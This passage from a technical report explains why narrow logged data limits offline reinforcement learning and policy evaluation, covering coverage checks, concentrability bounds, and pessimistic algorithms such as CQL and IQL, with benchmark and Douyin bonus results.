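Outside its training range, the narrow evaluator scored barely better than an evaluator that predicted zero revenue for every offer, which would score exactly 1. Inside that range, it did as well as the full evaluator did on the full band, despite having fewer records. The poor score outside the range was therefore due to the narrowness of the training data, not the amount.

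The bonus size may not explain the whole difference. Users receive several offers in a session, and the researchers cut each session off at the first offer outside the central band. A uniform draw lands in that band only 40% of the time, so the central log consists mostly of early offers and leaves out many later ones. The team's separate simulation model was also less accurate on longer sessions, which suggests that later offers are harder to predict regardless of bonus size.

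Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the problem affects the evaluation of whole policies. They trained three policies on the central log. One imitated the production decisions, one also accounted for cost, and the third put an extreme weight on cost. The average bonuses of the first two stayed within the central band for all six groups of users, ordered by advertising value, and the two evaluators gave nearly the same estimates for them. The third policy repeatedly left the band, and the narrow evaluator overestimated both its cost and its revenue compared with the full evaluator. The error in cost was larger, so the narrow evaluator underestimated net profit.

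An operator using the narrow evaluator would have undervalued this policy, so a model does not always overestimate outside its range. The test is limited because it compares one model with another, not with live results, and even the full evaluator has no data beyond ±50%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the evaluator's rankings are trustworthy only locally and that training should limit how far a policy's bonuses drift from the logged ones.

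### Using random traffic to audit a production log

An operator with a little random traffic can compare it with the ordinary log. *When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this with KuaiRand, a public log of short-video recommendations. In some recommendation lists, the app had replaced one video with a uniform random choice from a pool of 7,583 videos. The paper compares these insertions with ordinary recommendations from the same pool, shown to the same 12,472 users.

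The random log contained 7,274 videos and the ordinary log 5,494, with 5,486 in both. Restricting the comparison to these shared videos kept 99.98% of the ordinary records but only 75.97% of the random ones, so about a quarter of the random records were for videos missing from the ordinary log.

Videos are missing from the ordinary log because the app concentrated its views on other videos, not because the log was smaller. The log had about 180,000 views, enough to show each of the 7,274 videos about 25 times if the app had spread them evenly.

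The ordinary log was misleading even about videos that appeared in both logs. Users watched on average 34% of a recommended video but 13% of a randomly inserted one, counting each view as at most one full watch. The researchers calculated the average for each of 38 content categories and split the total squared difference between the logs by source. About 72% came from the same videos getting different average responses in the two logs, and 24% from a different mix of the shared videos. Videos that appeared only in the random log contributed 3.65%.

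The first part may reflect who saw a video, when, and where in the list, because a recommender shows a video when it expects a good response. An operator who only checks that every video occurs somewhere in the log would miss this. The operator needs to check whether the log includes a given video being shown to similar users. The small contribution of missing videos also applies only to category averages, so it doesn't show that any particular missing video was unimportant.

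Zhang and colleagues describe these percentages as accounting, not as causes. Their main comparison covers 17 days and the roughly half of eligible users whose ordinary recommendations included at least five categories. In a similar group, they also used the random traffic to measure the gap for each category in late April, then corrected ordinary averages from early May by that amount. This reduced the average error from 0.185 to 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, while applying one correction to all categories reduced it to 0.053.

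### What the standard checks miss

Effective sample size is the easiest check to run. It depends only on the importance weights, as *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) points out, so an operator can calculate it before any outcomes arrive. It can show that a large log contains very little useful data. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) reports an evaluation of stroke treatment in which records from 44,894 patients had an effective size of 93.6, or 0.21%. The paper cites 10% as a common minimum for reliable weighted estimates.

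A percentage alone can mislead, however. Three possible logs for the delivery service show why:

| Log | Target policy | Effective sample size | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 rounds, five values equally often | Always 1.2 | 2,000 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 rounds, 1% at 1.2 | Always 1.2 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 rounds, all at 1.0 | 1.0 or 1.2, half each | 1,000,000 | 0.5 |

The second log fails the 10% rule, yet it gives a more precise average than the first, which passes. The third has no data on half of the target policy's decisions, but its effective sample size is perfect because every record has the same weight of 0.5 and the formula measures only differences between weights. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) warns that a low value indicates a problem but a high value does not prove that the estimate is good, and the third log is an extreme case of this.

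A low effective sample size doesn't always require new settings either. In a simulation with weak overlap, Zhang and colleagues found an effective sample size of 5.3% of the records. Collecting five times as many views per user reduced the error of the weighted estimate from 0.054 to 0.026. This is close to the reduction expected if the error were all sampling noise, so the old policy was already trying the right actions, but rarely.

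Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest checking how much of the total weight belongs to the most heavily weighted record, with 1% as a possible limit. This catches estimates that depend on one lucky record, but it fails on the third log for the same reason as effective sample size. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a similar counterexample.

The average weight does catch that case. Sachdeva and colleagues showed that it estimates the share of the target policy's actions that have support, which is 0.5 here. It is worse at separating impossible actions from rare ones. In the coin example every outcome is possible, but with only a thousand draws the average weight would usually be around 0.2. An overall average can also hide a local gap. If the delivery service has fifty equally common kinds of context and the log has no support in one of them, the average is still 0.98. The unsupported context might be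 the rainy dinner hour, so the operator should calculate the average separately for each kind of context.

The clipped mass, 1 − Ŵ, includes both unsupported actions and those with very large weights. Unlike the other checks, it can be converted into a possible error in the policy's value. But it depends on the choice of R, and the resulting interval depends on the assumed limits on the outcome. Delivery times, for example, have no natural maximum, so the service would have to choose one. If the logged propensities are wrong, all of these weight-based checks can be wrong too.

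Operators who use a reward model also need to check its inputs. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends plotting which situations and actions each policy visits, and calculating leverage scores, which measure how heavily a fitted model relies on individual records. A score near 1 means the fit in some direction depends on very little data. But leverage scores assume the model has the right form. For a straight line fitted to a million rounds whose inputs have a standard deviation of 0.02, the leverage at 1.2 is only about 0.0001, even though the log has no rounds near 1.2.

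Checks on single decisions can also miss situations that only a new policy would create. In a simulated discount problem, Rawat evaluated policies from a log in which every action had support. Under the best policy, though, 75% of visits were to states where customers had come to expect a smaller discount than in 99% of the logged states.

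## Why is the gap worse when decisions come in sequences?

When each decision stands alone, a new policy faces the same contexts as the old one, so only actions can be missing from the log. In a sequence, a new policy can take actions that are common in the log and still reach states that the log hardly contains. The learner therefore needs a log that covers states as well as actions.

Suppose the delivery service uses 1.0 in 80% of rounds and each of the four other values in 5%, and counts one district's dinner shift as a session. If the first five rounds all use 1.2, the backlog is gone but every courier is out with a single order. Assume that nothing else leads to this state. The software draws each value independently, so the probability of five in a row is 0.05⁵, or about 1 in 3.2 million, and ten million sessions contain about three visits. The number of visits depends steeply on the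 length of the run and on how often the service uses 1.2:

| Opening rounds at 1.2 | Sessions out of ten million, with 1.2 in 1% of rounds | With 1.2 in 5% | With 1.2 in 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 25,000 | 400,000 |
| 3 | 10 | 1,250 | 80,000 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 3 | 3,200 |

A check of single actions would find nothing wrong with the 5% log, because half a million sessions open with 1.2. But the learner also has to decide what to do after the fifth round, and three visits are far too few to compare five settings. Reweighting doesn't help either. The importance weight for a run of five is 20⁵, or 3.2 million, which again leaves an effective sample size of about three. (Drawing one value per session and keeping it would give 500,000 such runs.)

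### How value learning turns the gap into error

Many algorithms learn an action value, Q(s, a), which is the return from taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions afterwards. In Q-learning, the standard method of this kind, the learner takes each logged step from state s to state s′ with reward r and moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′).

The reward comes from the log, but the second term is the learner's own estimate of later rewards. Researchers call this reuse of estimates bootstrapping, unrelated to the resampling method of the same name. The maximum covers every action available in s′, including those the behaviour policy rarely or never took there.

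Suppose all five multipliers are truly worth 10 in s′. The estimate for the multiplier 1.0 rests on thousands of records and is very close to 10. The other four estimates rest on a handful of records each and are 9.0, 10.4, 11.2 and 9.4. Their errors average zero, but the maximum is 11.2, which is 1.2 too high. This bias is systematic. If the four errors are independent and normal with a standard error of 1, the maximum is about 1.05 too high on average.

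The update then passes the error back to the action that led to s′. With γ = 0.99, that action gets a value about 1.2 too high, even if the log contains a million records of it. The next update passes the error back another step, and each state along the way can add its own. If the maximum adds an error of b at every state, the total approaches b/(1 − γ), which is 100b here. The finished policy then chooses actions that lead to the overrated states and takes the overrated actions there.

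More records of the production setting do not solve this problem. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two actions whose average rewards are 1 and 0, with noise of standard deviation 1. The log contains one record of the worse action, and the rest are of the better one. A learner that picks the action with the higher average in the log chooses the worse one about 16% of the time, however long the log is.

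A system that retrains on the results of its own choices usually corrects such overestimates, but an offline learner can't. Pessimistic algorithms subtract an allowance for uncertainty from each action's estimated value before comparing actions.

Neural networks add another difficulty because they extrapolate a value for every action, including untried ones, which a table of values can leave at zero. A network's errors need not average out to zero or shrink as the log grows.

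### The tandem experiments

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) tested how much each part of this account matters by training pairs of neural networks on Atari video games. The active network played the game and learned from the results, usually taking the action it rated highest and occasionally a random one. The passive network had the same architecture but different starting weights, and it trained on the same batches of data in the same order. It played only when the researchers measured its score, and its choices never entered the training data.

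The basic experiment covered 57 games, with 200 million steps of play per run, and most of the follow-up tests used four of them. The passive network generally scored far below the active one, although the same data was enough for the active one to learn the game. After 100 million steps, the two networks preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network greatly overestimated some action values, and the overestimates grew during training.

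To test the role of bootstrapping, the researchers calculated the passive network's targets from the active network's estimates. The overestimation disappeared, but the gap in scores shrank only slightly. So the backward spread of errors widens the gap but isn't its main cause, at least in these games.

In a second design, the researchers trained one network normally, copied its weights and stopped the original from learning. The original kept playing, and the passive copy trained on the resulting data. The copy started as a strong player and learned from data generated by its own initial policy, but its score collapsed in all but the easiest games. The same thing happened when the copy learned only to predict the total reward that followed each logged action, which involves no maximisation over actions and no bootstrapping. Its predictions became accurate for the actions the original usually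 took but were poor for rare ones, so a policy that picks the action with the highest prediction will sometimes pick a rare action whose reward is overestimated.

This leaves the combination of narrow data and a flexible network as the main cause, and other tests support this. The passive network did relatively better when the active one took more random actions. It did worse with extra training on the same data. When the two networks shared all layers except the last, so that the passive one learned only a linear function of shared features, it did as well as the active one.

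The passive network also improved a lot when 10% to 20% of its training data came from its own play, and a half-and-half mixture closed the gap. These figures are shares of the training data, not shares of live traffic to randomise. The useful data came from the policy being trained, including the states its mistakes led to, and small random changes around an old policy may never reach those states. The algorithm in these experiments had no safeguards for training on a fixed log, so the results don't show how badly a more cautious one would do.

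### Measuring coverage of states and actions

Theorists summarise the mismatch between a log and a policy in one number, the concentrability coefficient. Let d(s, a) be the share of its time that policy π spends taking action a in state s, with later steps counting for less if the problem discounts them. Let μ(s, a) be the share of the log's records with that state and action. The coefficient is the largest ratio between the two:

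C = max d(s, a) / μ(s, a), over all states and actions.

C is the largest importance weight, once the weights account for states as well as actions. It is 1 if the policy matches the logged behaviour exactly, and infinite if the policy visits a state that is missing from the log. For a single decision where the delivery service would always use 1.2, C is 1/0.05 = 20. A policy that uses 1.2 for five rounds and then returns to 1.0 reaches the rare state in every session. In the log, that state occurs once in 3.2 million sessions and is followed by 1.0 80% of the time, so C is 3.2 million / 0.8 = 4 million.

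Older theory required a bound on C for every possible policy, so the log had to cover even the states that terrible policies would visit. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, require only that the log cover one good policy, usually the best one, whose coefficient they write as C*.

If the log covers every policy, the learner can evaluate any candidate accurately given enough data, so bad policies eventually stop looking good. Covering just one good policy takes much less data, but some bad policies may still look excellent by chance, so the learner has to be pessimistic about whatever the log covers poorly.

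For problems small enough to store a separate value for each state and action, researchers now know how many records the second approach needs. Chen, Chi and colleagues give the number, apart from a constant and a logarithmic factor, as

S C* / ((1 − γ)³ ε²),

where S is the number of states and ε is how far the learned policy may fall short of the best one. In the worst case, no algorithm can do substantially better. The 2021 analysis by Rashidinejad and colleagues needed two more factors of 1/(1 − γ), which at γ = 0.99 means 10,000 times as many records. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also describes the question as settled for methods that first estimate how the system behaves and then plan with that estimate.

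Suppose there are 50 states, γ = 0.9, rewards are between 0 and 1, and the allowed shortfall is 0.5 out of a maximum possible return of 10. The formula then gives 4 million records when C* = 20 and 800 billion when C* = 4 million. Cutting the use of 1.2 from 5% to 1% multiplies the number of records needed by 5 for a single decision and by about 3,000 for a run of five decisions.

A learner that can try any action in any state of a simulator needs about S A / ((1 − γ)³ ε²) samples, where A is the number of actions. A log from a nearly optimal policy has C* close to 1, and a learner using it can need fewer records than that because none are taken up by bad actions. Rashidinejad and colleagues also find that with such a log, the shortfall can shrink in proportion to 1/N instead of 1/√N, where N is the number of records. Ten times as much data then cuts the shortfall by a factor of ten instead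 of about three.

So a narrow log is fine if the production policy is already close to the best, but the operator can't tell from the log whether it is. If a much better policy exists but the log doesn't cover it, these results guarantee only a policy about as good as the best one the log covers, which may be the production policy itself.

### When the operator fixes the logging policy in advance

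The formula takes C* as given, but an operator who is planning data collection wants to know whether some behaviour policy will keep it small. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, show that in the worst case none will. They assume a finite number of states and actions, sessions of H steps, and a behaviour policy that the operator chooses without knowing the system and never adapts. Any learning algorithm then needs at least on the order of

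A^min(S − 1, H) / ε²

sessions for some systems.

The hard case resembles a combination lock, in which only one sequence of actions leads to the reward. With five settings to choose from in each of ten rounds, a policy that chooses uniformly at random finds the combination about once in 10 million sessions. Xiao and colleagues prove that uniform choice is the best fixed policy in the worst case. If the service uses each correct setting only 5% of the time, one success takes about 10 trillion sessions.

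A learner that can adapt has a far easier task, because once it finds the first correct action, it can repeat that action and spend its next attempts on the second. If it can see when it has made progress, it needs at most five attempts for each of the ten positions, or 50 sessions in all. This is a strong reason to collect data in several rounds, each building on the results of the last.

Xiao and colleagues show that a good production policy need not make the problem easier. Even if the behaviour policy falls short of the best by only 2ε, halving that shortfall can still take exponentially many sessions. They also criticise the usual test data for offline algorithms as unrealistic, because nearly all the promising results come from logs of a slightly randomised, nearly optimal policy. Such logs make C* look more manageable than it may be in a business.

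This is consistent with the formula of Chen, Chi and colleagues. The number of records needed grows only in proportion to C*, but C* can grow exponentially with the length of the session.

### When there are too many states to list

A real dispatch system never sees exactly the same arrangement of orders and couriers twice, so the learner has to generalise from one state to another. It usually chooses from a class of candidate value functions, such as those a given neural network can represent. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) prove in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* that good coverage and a class containing the true function are not enough.

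Any algorithm needs a number of records that grows at least with the cube root of the number of states, even though the assumptions look generous. There are two actions and only two candidate value functions, one of which is correct for every policy, and the coefficient C is at most 16 for all policies, good and bad.

In their example, leaving discounting aside, the first action pays 3/8 on average. The second leads to one of a huge number of intermediate states, and from there to a payment of 1 or 0. There are two versions of this world:

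- In the first version, the second action can lead to half of the intermediate states, and each of these pays with probability 1/4. The first action is better.
- In the second version, it can lead to only a quarter of them, but each pays with probability 1/2. The second action is better.

The log samples all the intermediate states evenly, including those that no policy can reach. In both versions, one eighth of these records lead to the payment of 1, and the frequencies of all other outcomes match too. To tell the versions apart, the learner has to work out which states are reachable. That requires seeing some states more than once, which almost never happens when the sample is small and the number of states is huge. The candidate value functions don't help, because each gives all intermediate states the same value.

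This limit grows only with the cube root of the number of states. With the constant in the proof, it applies to a log of ten million records only when there are at least about 8 × 10²⁴ states. But 83 yes-or-no features are enough to describe that many, and recommenders often use more.

Foster and colleagues also prove a version that doesn't depend on unreachable states, because the data come from policies that someone could run. *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data* (Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2024) goes further for evaluating a given policy. Even if the log contains complete sessions from one behaviour policy, the number of sessions needed can grow exponentially with their length, while the coefficient grows only polynomially.

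More favourable results need stronger assumptions about the value functions. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline reinforcement learning, lists a result by Tkachuk and colleagues that assumes every policy's value is a weighted sum of known features. The result also requires that the log comes from running a policy and covers all other policies. Under these conditions, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and does not depend exponentially on session length.

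*On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) shows that a log covering only one good policy is still not enough, even when a condition called completeness holds. Completeness, which many positive results use, requires that applying the learning update to any candidate function gives another function the learner can represent.

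In their example, the learner first chooses between two actions whose immediate rewards differ by a small amount Δ. The better one leads to a final state where the logged action gives a reward of 1. The other leads to a final state where the logged action gives 0, one untried action gives 1 and another gives −2. Someone who knew the system could recover from the wrong first choice by taking the untried action that gives 1, so the two first choices differ in true value by only Δ. But the log doesn't show which untried action that is, so a learner that makes the wrong first choice loses more than 1 in total reward. With enough intermediate states, finding the better first action takes about 1/Δ² records, however large a loss the operator would accept. Liu and colleagues show that the problem becomes manageable if the best action is clearly better than the rest, or if the objective penalises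 departures from a reference policy.

### Which systems avoid the worst cases

These results describe the hardest systems that fit the assumptions, and many live systems are easier. The exponent in Xiao and colleagues' result is the smaller of the number of steps and roughly the number of states, so the problem is tractable when either is small. An ad choice that affects only the next click is close to a single decision. If the effect of a dispatch multiplier fades after three rounds, because the couriers are back by then, the service only needs data on runs of three rounds. If the multiplier is set to 1.2 in 5% of rounds, ten million sessions contain 1,250 that open with three rounds at 1.2. Most businesses also see partial results along the way, such as the delivery time of each order, whereas a combination lock gives no reward until the last step.

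Mistakes matter less if the system recovers from them by itself. Pong was an exception in the tandem experiments because the passive network learned it well. Ostrovski and colleagues point out that Pong has only three actions and that in many states the choice of action has no lasting effect.

Foster and colleagues list conditions that rule out their worst case. One is that the current state and action fully determine the next state, which is true of some games and software but not of city traffic. Another is that no single step leads to any state much more often than that state appears in the log. Dispatch may come close to meeting the second condition if the next round depends mostly on new orders, which arrive at random.

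The gap is worse when earlier decisions have lasting effects, as they do on customers' expectations in Rawat's discount problem. Health apps have a similar problem if a person's patience depends on weeks of earlier prompts. In these cases, the operator has to check how often the log contains a whole run of unusual decisions, not just single ones.

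## Can cautious learning algorithms make up for missing exploration?

Cautious algorithms only partly make up for missing exploration. They stop a learner from choosing a setting merely because a few lucky records or a neural network's unreliable estimate makes it look good. But they do this by keeping the learner away from poorly covered settings, so they can't show that one of those settings is better.

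### How pessimism works

For a single decision, let r̂(a) be the average reward of action a in the log and r(a) its true average. A pessimistic learner subtracts an allowance b(a), such as two standard errors, and picks the action â with the highest r̂(a) − b(a). If every estimate is within its allowance of the truth, then for any other action a,

r(â) ≥ r̂(â) − b(â) ≥ r̂(a) − b(a) ≥ r(a) − 2b(a).

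The middle step holds because the learner chose â, and the outer steps hold because the estimates are close enough. The learner therefore loses at most 2b(a) compared with action a, however badly the log covers the other actions. In the earlier example, an ordinary learner chose the bad action with a single record 16% of the time. An allowance of two standard errors cuts this to about 0.1%.

This protection would cause the delivery service to miss some improvements. Suppose 80% of its rounds are on time and its log has 200 rounds at 1.2 in the rainy dinner hour. With a margin of two standard errors, the learner switches to 1.2 only if the estimated gain is above about 5 percentage points. It would miss a real gain of 3 points about three times in four. With no records at 1.2, it has to assume the worst and never switches.

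In a sequence of decisions, the learner also avoids actions that lead to poorly covered states. Given enough records, it does nearly as well as the best policy the log covers, but it does not discover better actions outside that coverage.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) shows the drawback of caution with a choice between two options. The log contains only the first, which gives a reward half the time. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, the learner always picks the first option, even when the second is far better. The researchers also trained a learner without the penalty on many different guesses about the second option. After launch, this learner briefly tries the second option and keeps it if it gives more reward. It collects slightly less reward than the cautious learner when the second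 option is worse, and much more when that option is better.

This learner succeeds by exploring while it makes live decisions, so it postpones exploration rather than removing the need for it. It also needs a reasonable model of the world to train in. On benchmark data of medium quality, the full version of the algorithm was among the best methods on 5 of 7 data sets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with narrow coverage.

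### Staying close to the logged actions

The simplest cautious method is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to imitate the logged actions and ignores rewards. Several algorithms allow limited departures from imitation. BCQ, from 2019, trains one network to propose actions like those in the log and a second to shift each proposal by up to a fixed amount. The policy takes the candidate with the highest estimated value. If the delivery service drew ten candidates per round, a setting of 1.2 would be among the original proposals in only about 10% of rounds, even in contexts where it was the best setting.

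TD3+BC, from 2021, instead charges the policy for its distance from the logged action. In the form that Zhao and colleagues use for part of their work on Douyin's bonuses, the policy π maximises the average over the log of

α Q(s, π(s)) / |Q| − (π(s) − a)²,

where a is the logged action and |Q| is the average size of the estimated values. Suppose the estimated value rises in a straight line, by g times its average size for each unit of the multiplier. Setting the derivative to zero moves the policy αg/2 away from the average logged setting. With α = 1 and g = 0.2, the multiplier goes from 1.0 to 1.1. The formula doesn't depend on how many records lie near 1.1, so a confident but wrong slope can still take the policy outside the data.

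Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, put several of these constraints on one scale. Their ideal policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to

π₀(a | s)ᵏ × exp(Q(s, a) / T),

where π₀ is the behaviour policy and T sets how strongly values influence the choice. Suppose the log has 1.0 in 96% of rounds and 1.2 in 1%. With k = 1, the policy uses 1.2 as often as 1.0 only if 1.2 is worth 4.6T more, because the logarithm of 96 is about 4.6. With k = 2 it must be worth 9.1T more. At k = 0, any advantage is enough, provided that the log contains the action at all.

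This penalty depends on an action's share of the log, not its number of records. Ten records at 1.2 in a log of a thousand get the same penalty as 10,000 in a million, although 10,000 records give a good estimate of the setting's average. An operator with a huge, narrow log can therefore end up with a policy more cautious than the evidence requires. ACPO, Han and colleagues' algorithm based on this formula, adjusts k during training so that the engineer doesn't have to fix it in advance.

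### Lowering the values of unlogged actions

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, leaves the policy free and changes the estimated values. To the usual squared error it adds a penalty:

β × (average Q of candidate actions − average Q of logged actions).

Training then pushes down the values of actions that the learner might take and pushes up those of actions in the log. For a table with a separate value for each action, setting the derivative to zero gives

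Q(s, a) = target − (β/2) × (q(a) / π₀(a | s) − 1),

where q(a) is the probability of proposing a as a candidate and the target is the value that ordinary learning would give. The ratio is an importance weight. If the five multipliers are equally likely candidates, the estimate for 1.2 drops by 19 × β/2 when it makes up 1% of the log, and by 3 × β/2 when it makes up 5%. The estimate for 1.0 rises slightly. An action with no records has no squared error to hold its value up, so its value in the table keeps falling.

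Other methods apply pessimism inside a learned model of the environment. MOPO, for example, trains several models and subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward wherever their predictions differ. This lets the learner train on situations missing from the log, but only where the predictions agree, and even those can be wrong.

### Learning only from logged actions

Implicit Q-learning, or IQL, never needs the value of an action that the log lacks. It replaces the maximum in ordinary Q-learning, where overestimates enter, with a number V(s) that it fits to logged actions only, by minimising the average of

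|τ − 1[Q(s, a) < V(s)]| × (Q(s, a) − V(s))².

The term in square brackets is 1 when the action is worth less than V(s) and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5, V(s) is the average value of the logged actions. As τ approaches 1, better actions get more weight, and V(s) approaches the value of the best logged action.

A narrow log weakens this mechanism. Suppose that in some state the setting 1.2 is worth 12 and every other setting is worth 10. With Zhao and colleagues' value of τ = 0.7, V(s) is only 10.05 if 1.2 makes up 1% of the log, compared with 10.7 if it makes up 20%. At 1%, the learner therefore plans earlier rounds almost as if the service would stay at its production setting later. Raising τ to 0.99 lifts V(s) to 11 but makes the estimate more sensitive to records whose outcomes were good by chance.

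### What happened on narrow benchmark data

Qin and colleagues tested cautious algorithms on narrow data when they introduced NeoRL in 2021. Their 51 tasks covered simulated robots, an industrial plant, share trading and energy storage in buildings. The data came from policies that earned roughly 25%, 50% or 75% of an expert's return.

One study compared each learned policy with the working policy without its added noise, because an operator could keep running that instead. On one task with a hopping robot, the noisy data averaged a return of 1,551, while the same policy without noise earned 2,294. A learned policy that scored 2,000 would beat the average in its training data but still do worse than the noise-free policy. Behaviour cloning often matched the noise-free policy's return because it averaged out the noise.

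The six methods failed to beat cloning in 153 of 306 comparisons. CQL beat cloning in 84% of its comparisons and was the only method significantly better than either cloning or the working policy across all tasks.

The nine industrial tasks are closest to a live system that never explores, because Qin and colleagues added no noise to the actions. On six of them, CQL scored within 3% of the working policy. BCQ did worse than random actions on all nine. A method that trained a policy inside a learned model, with no safeguard against extrapolation, beat the working policy on seven. But on one running-robot task the same method scored −9, against 6,027 for the working policy. An operator with only a narrow log has no reliable way to know when such extrapolation will help.

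Those results are now out of date. Ni and colleagues list average scores on the nine NeoRL robot data sets that later papers use, where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. CQL scores 56.1, and VIPO, a newer model-based method, scores 73.3. The working policies score about 48, based on the returns in the original paper, so the best algorithms now clearly improve on them. Newer methods don't always score higher, though. The method from *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) averages 52.5 in the same comparison, below CQL.

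The robot data are also less narrow than many business logs. Qin and colleagues added noise to the actions with 20% probability, while the delivery service in the running example leaves its production setting in only 4% of rounds.

Researchers also usually tune these algorithms by running the policies in the true simulator, which an operator does not have. Ni and colleagues state that they do this too, in line with the methods they compare against. When Qin and colleagues tried to choose among trained policies for a walking robot using the log alone, the ranking had almost no correlation with true performance. On a scale from 0 to 1, the top-ranked policy scored 0.09 on average, while a random choice would have scored 0.43.

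Zhao and colleagues had more success evaluating policies with a log that included random bonuses. Fitted Q evaluation, which had failed on NeoRL, and their own evaluator both matched the direction of the live test results in all four comparisons. Four comparisons are not many, but they suggest that exploration also helps with choosing a policy after training.

### Harder tasks in NeoRL-2

NeoRL-2, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds delayed effects, outside disturbances and small data sets. Its seven tasks include simulated industrial control, nuclear fusion and blood-sugar control. Han and colleagues report these normalised scores:

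| Method | Total over seven tasks | Blood-sugar task |
|---|---|---|
| Logged data | 426.2 | 73.9 |
| Behaviour cloning | 435.0 | 75.1 |
| CQL | 396.7 | 11.0 |
| TD3+BC | 448.6 | 74.2 |
| MOBILE (model-based) | 231.7 | 9.3 |
| ACPO | 512.2 | 94.9 |

The older methods, also included in the 2025 study, did either little better than the logged data or much worse. MOBILE beats CQL on the NeoRL robots but falls far behind it here. An operator can't assume that an algorithm that scores well on one set of narrow logs will do well on another.

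ACPO's total score is 20% higher than that of the data, so setting the caution better can extract more from the same records. It had the highest score on four of the seven tasks, but on a running-robot task with safety limits it scored 67.1, against 73.6 for the data. ACPO's designers produced these results from three training runs per task.

### Removing the penalty at Douyin

Zhao and colleagues tested what caution adds in a commercial system. They trained TD3+BC and IQL on Douyin's bonus log, with and without a learned model of users. The model generated artificial records in which the policy offered a bonus and the model predicted the response. These records made up as much as half of the training data. The researchers then ran every version with and without a penalty of the CQL type:

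| Method | Estimated profit change with the penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | +12.6% | +14.1% |
| TD3+BC with user model | +20.9% | −2.3% |
| IQL | +14.0% | +15.9% |
| IQL with user model | +20.8% | +3.5% |

Without the penalty, the learner could exploit the user model's mistakes, and nearly all of the estimated gain disappeared. The versions without a user model did slightly worse with the penalty, probably because TD3+BC and IQL are already cautious. The right amount of pessimism therefore depends on how much of the training data the user model generated.

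All these figures are estimates from an offline evaluator that uses much of the same information as the user model and predicts some of the same outcomes, so the two may make the same errors, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. They confirmed the value of the user model in live tests, though none of these tests removed the penalty alone. IQL with the model and the penalty earned 8.0% more net profit per user than TD3+BC at about the same bonus cost, and a later switch back to plain IQL lowered profit by 6.6%.

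The experiment shows that a cautious algorithm can make good use of exploration, but because the log already contained random bonuses, it doesn't show that such an algorithm can work without exploration.

### Fixed preference data for language models

Coverage also matters when developers tune language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on a fixed set of these pairs. Online methods use the pairs to fit a reward model, which then scores new answers from the language model to train it further. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO needs pairs covering every kind of answer the model could give, while online methods need coverage only of policies close to the starting model. Both approaches penalise drift from the starting model, but DPO can measure drift only on answers in the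 data. A hybrid that also measures drift on newly written answers did better than DPO.

These new answers come with no new human judgements, so they improve the learner's caution without supplying missing outcomes. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) improve the learner's caution without new answers. They use a penalty that grows faster when an answer becomes much more likely than under the starting model, and they prove that the data then need to cover only one good policy. Pessimistic methods usually offer this guarantee, but the model still has no sound basis for preferring the best answer if people never judged anything like it.

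### When narrow data keep a policy safe

Wider coverage is not always an advantage. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained cautious algorithms after replacing the true reward with zero, random numbers or its negative. On several data sets from a hopping robot, the resulting policies still moved forward and stayed upright better than the policy that had collected the data. A few beat policies trained on the true reward.

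The explanation starts with a small grid containing lava and a key, which is the goal. A recording stops as soon as the robot touches the lava, but a robot that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely. The learner treats anything beyond the end of a recording as the worst possible outcome. Even with a reward of zero everywhere, it therefore chooses the actions that keep it within the data for as long as possible, which lead to the key.

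Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately maximises whatever reward it is given while staying within the log's support over the long term. If every policy that stays within that support is good, the reward hardly matters. They call the tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct. Imitating logged actions doesn't produce it, because an action that is common in the log can still lead to a state where the logged trajectories end.

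A business could create this kind of protection unintentionally. Suppose managers at the delivery service switch off the dispatch software, and its logging, whenever the backlog grows too large. Long recordings would then come from shifts where the backlog stayed manageable, so a pessimistic learner would tend to avoid large backlogs even if an engineer had misspecified the reward. If the service instead recorded every shift to the end, the length of a recording would not indicate whether the backlog had stayed manageable.

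The experiments show the same limit. For a running robot whose recordings all had the same length, policies trained with wrong rewards were usually no better than the logged behaviour. When the data came from many different policies, learners with wrong rewards generally did worse than those with the true reward, because they could stay within the data in many ways, some of them bad. The effect also varied by algorithm, and CQL with wrong rewards failed on most data from a two-legged walking robot.

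Li and colleagues conclude that diverse data can hurt when the reward is unreliable. They also applied the effect by removing every unsafe step from a set of logs before training. Ordinary cautious algorithms then did about as well as specialised safe ones, although both did poorly on one group of tasks. They warn that a log can be biased towards behaviour the operator doesn't want, in which case even the correct reward may not produce a good policy.

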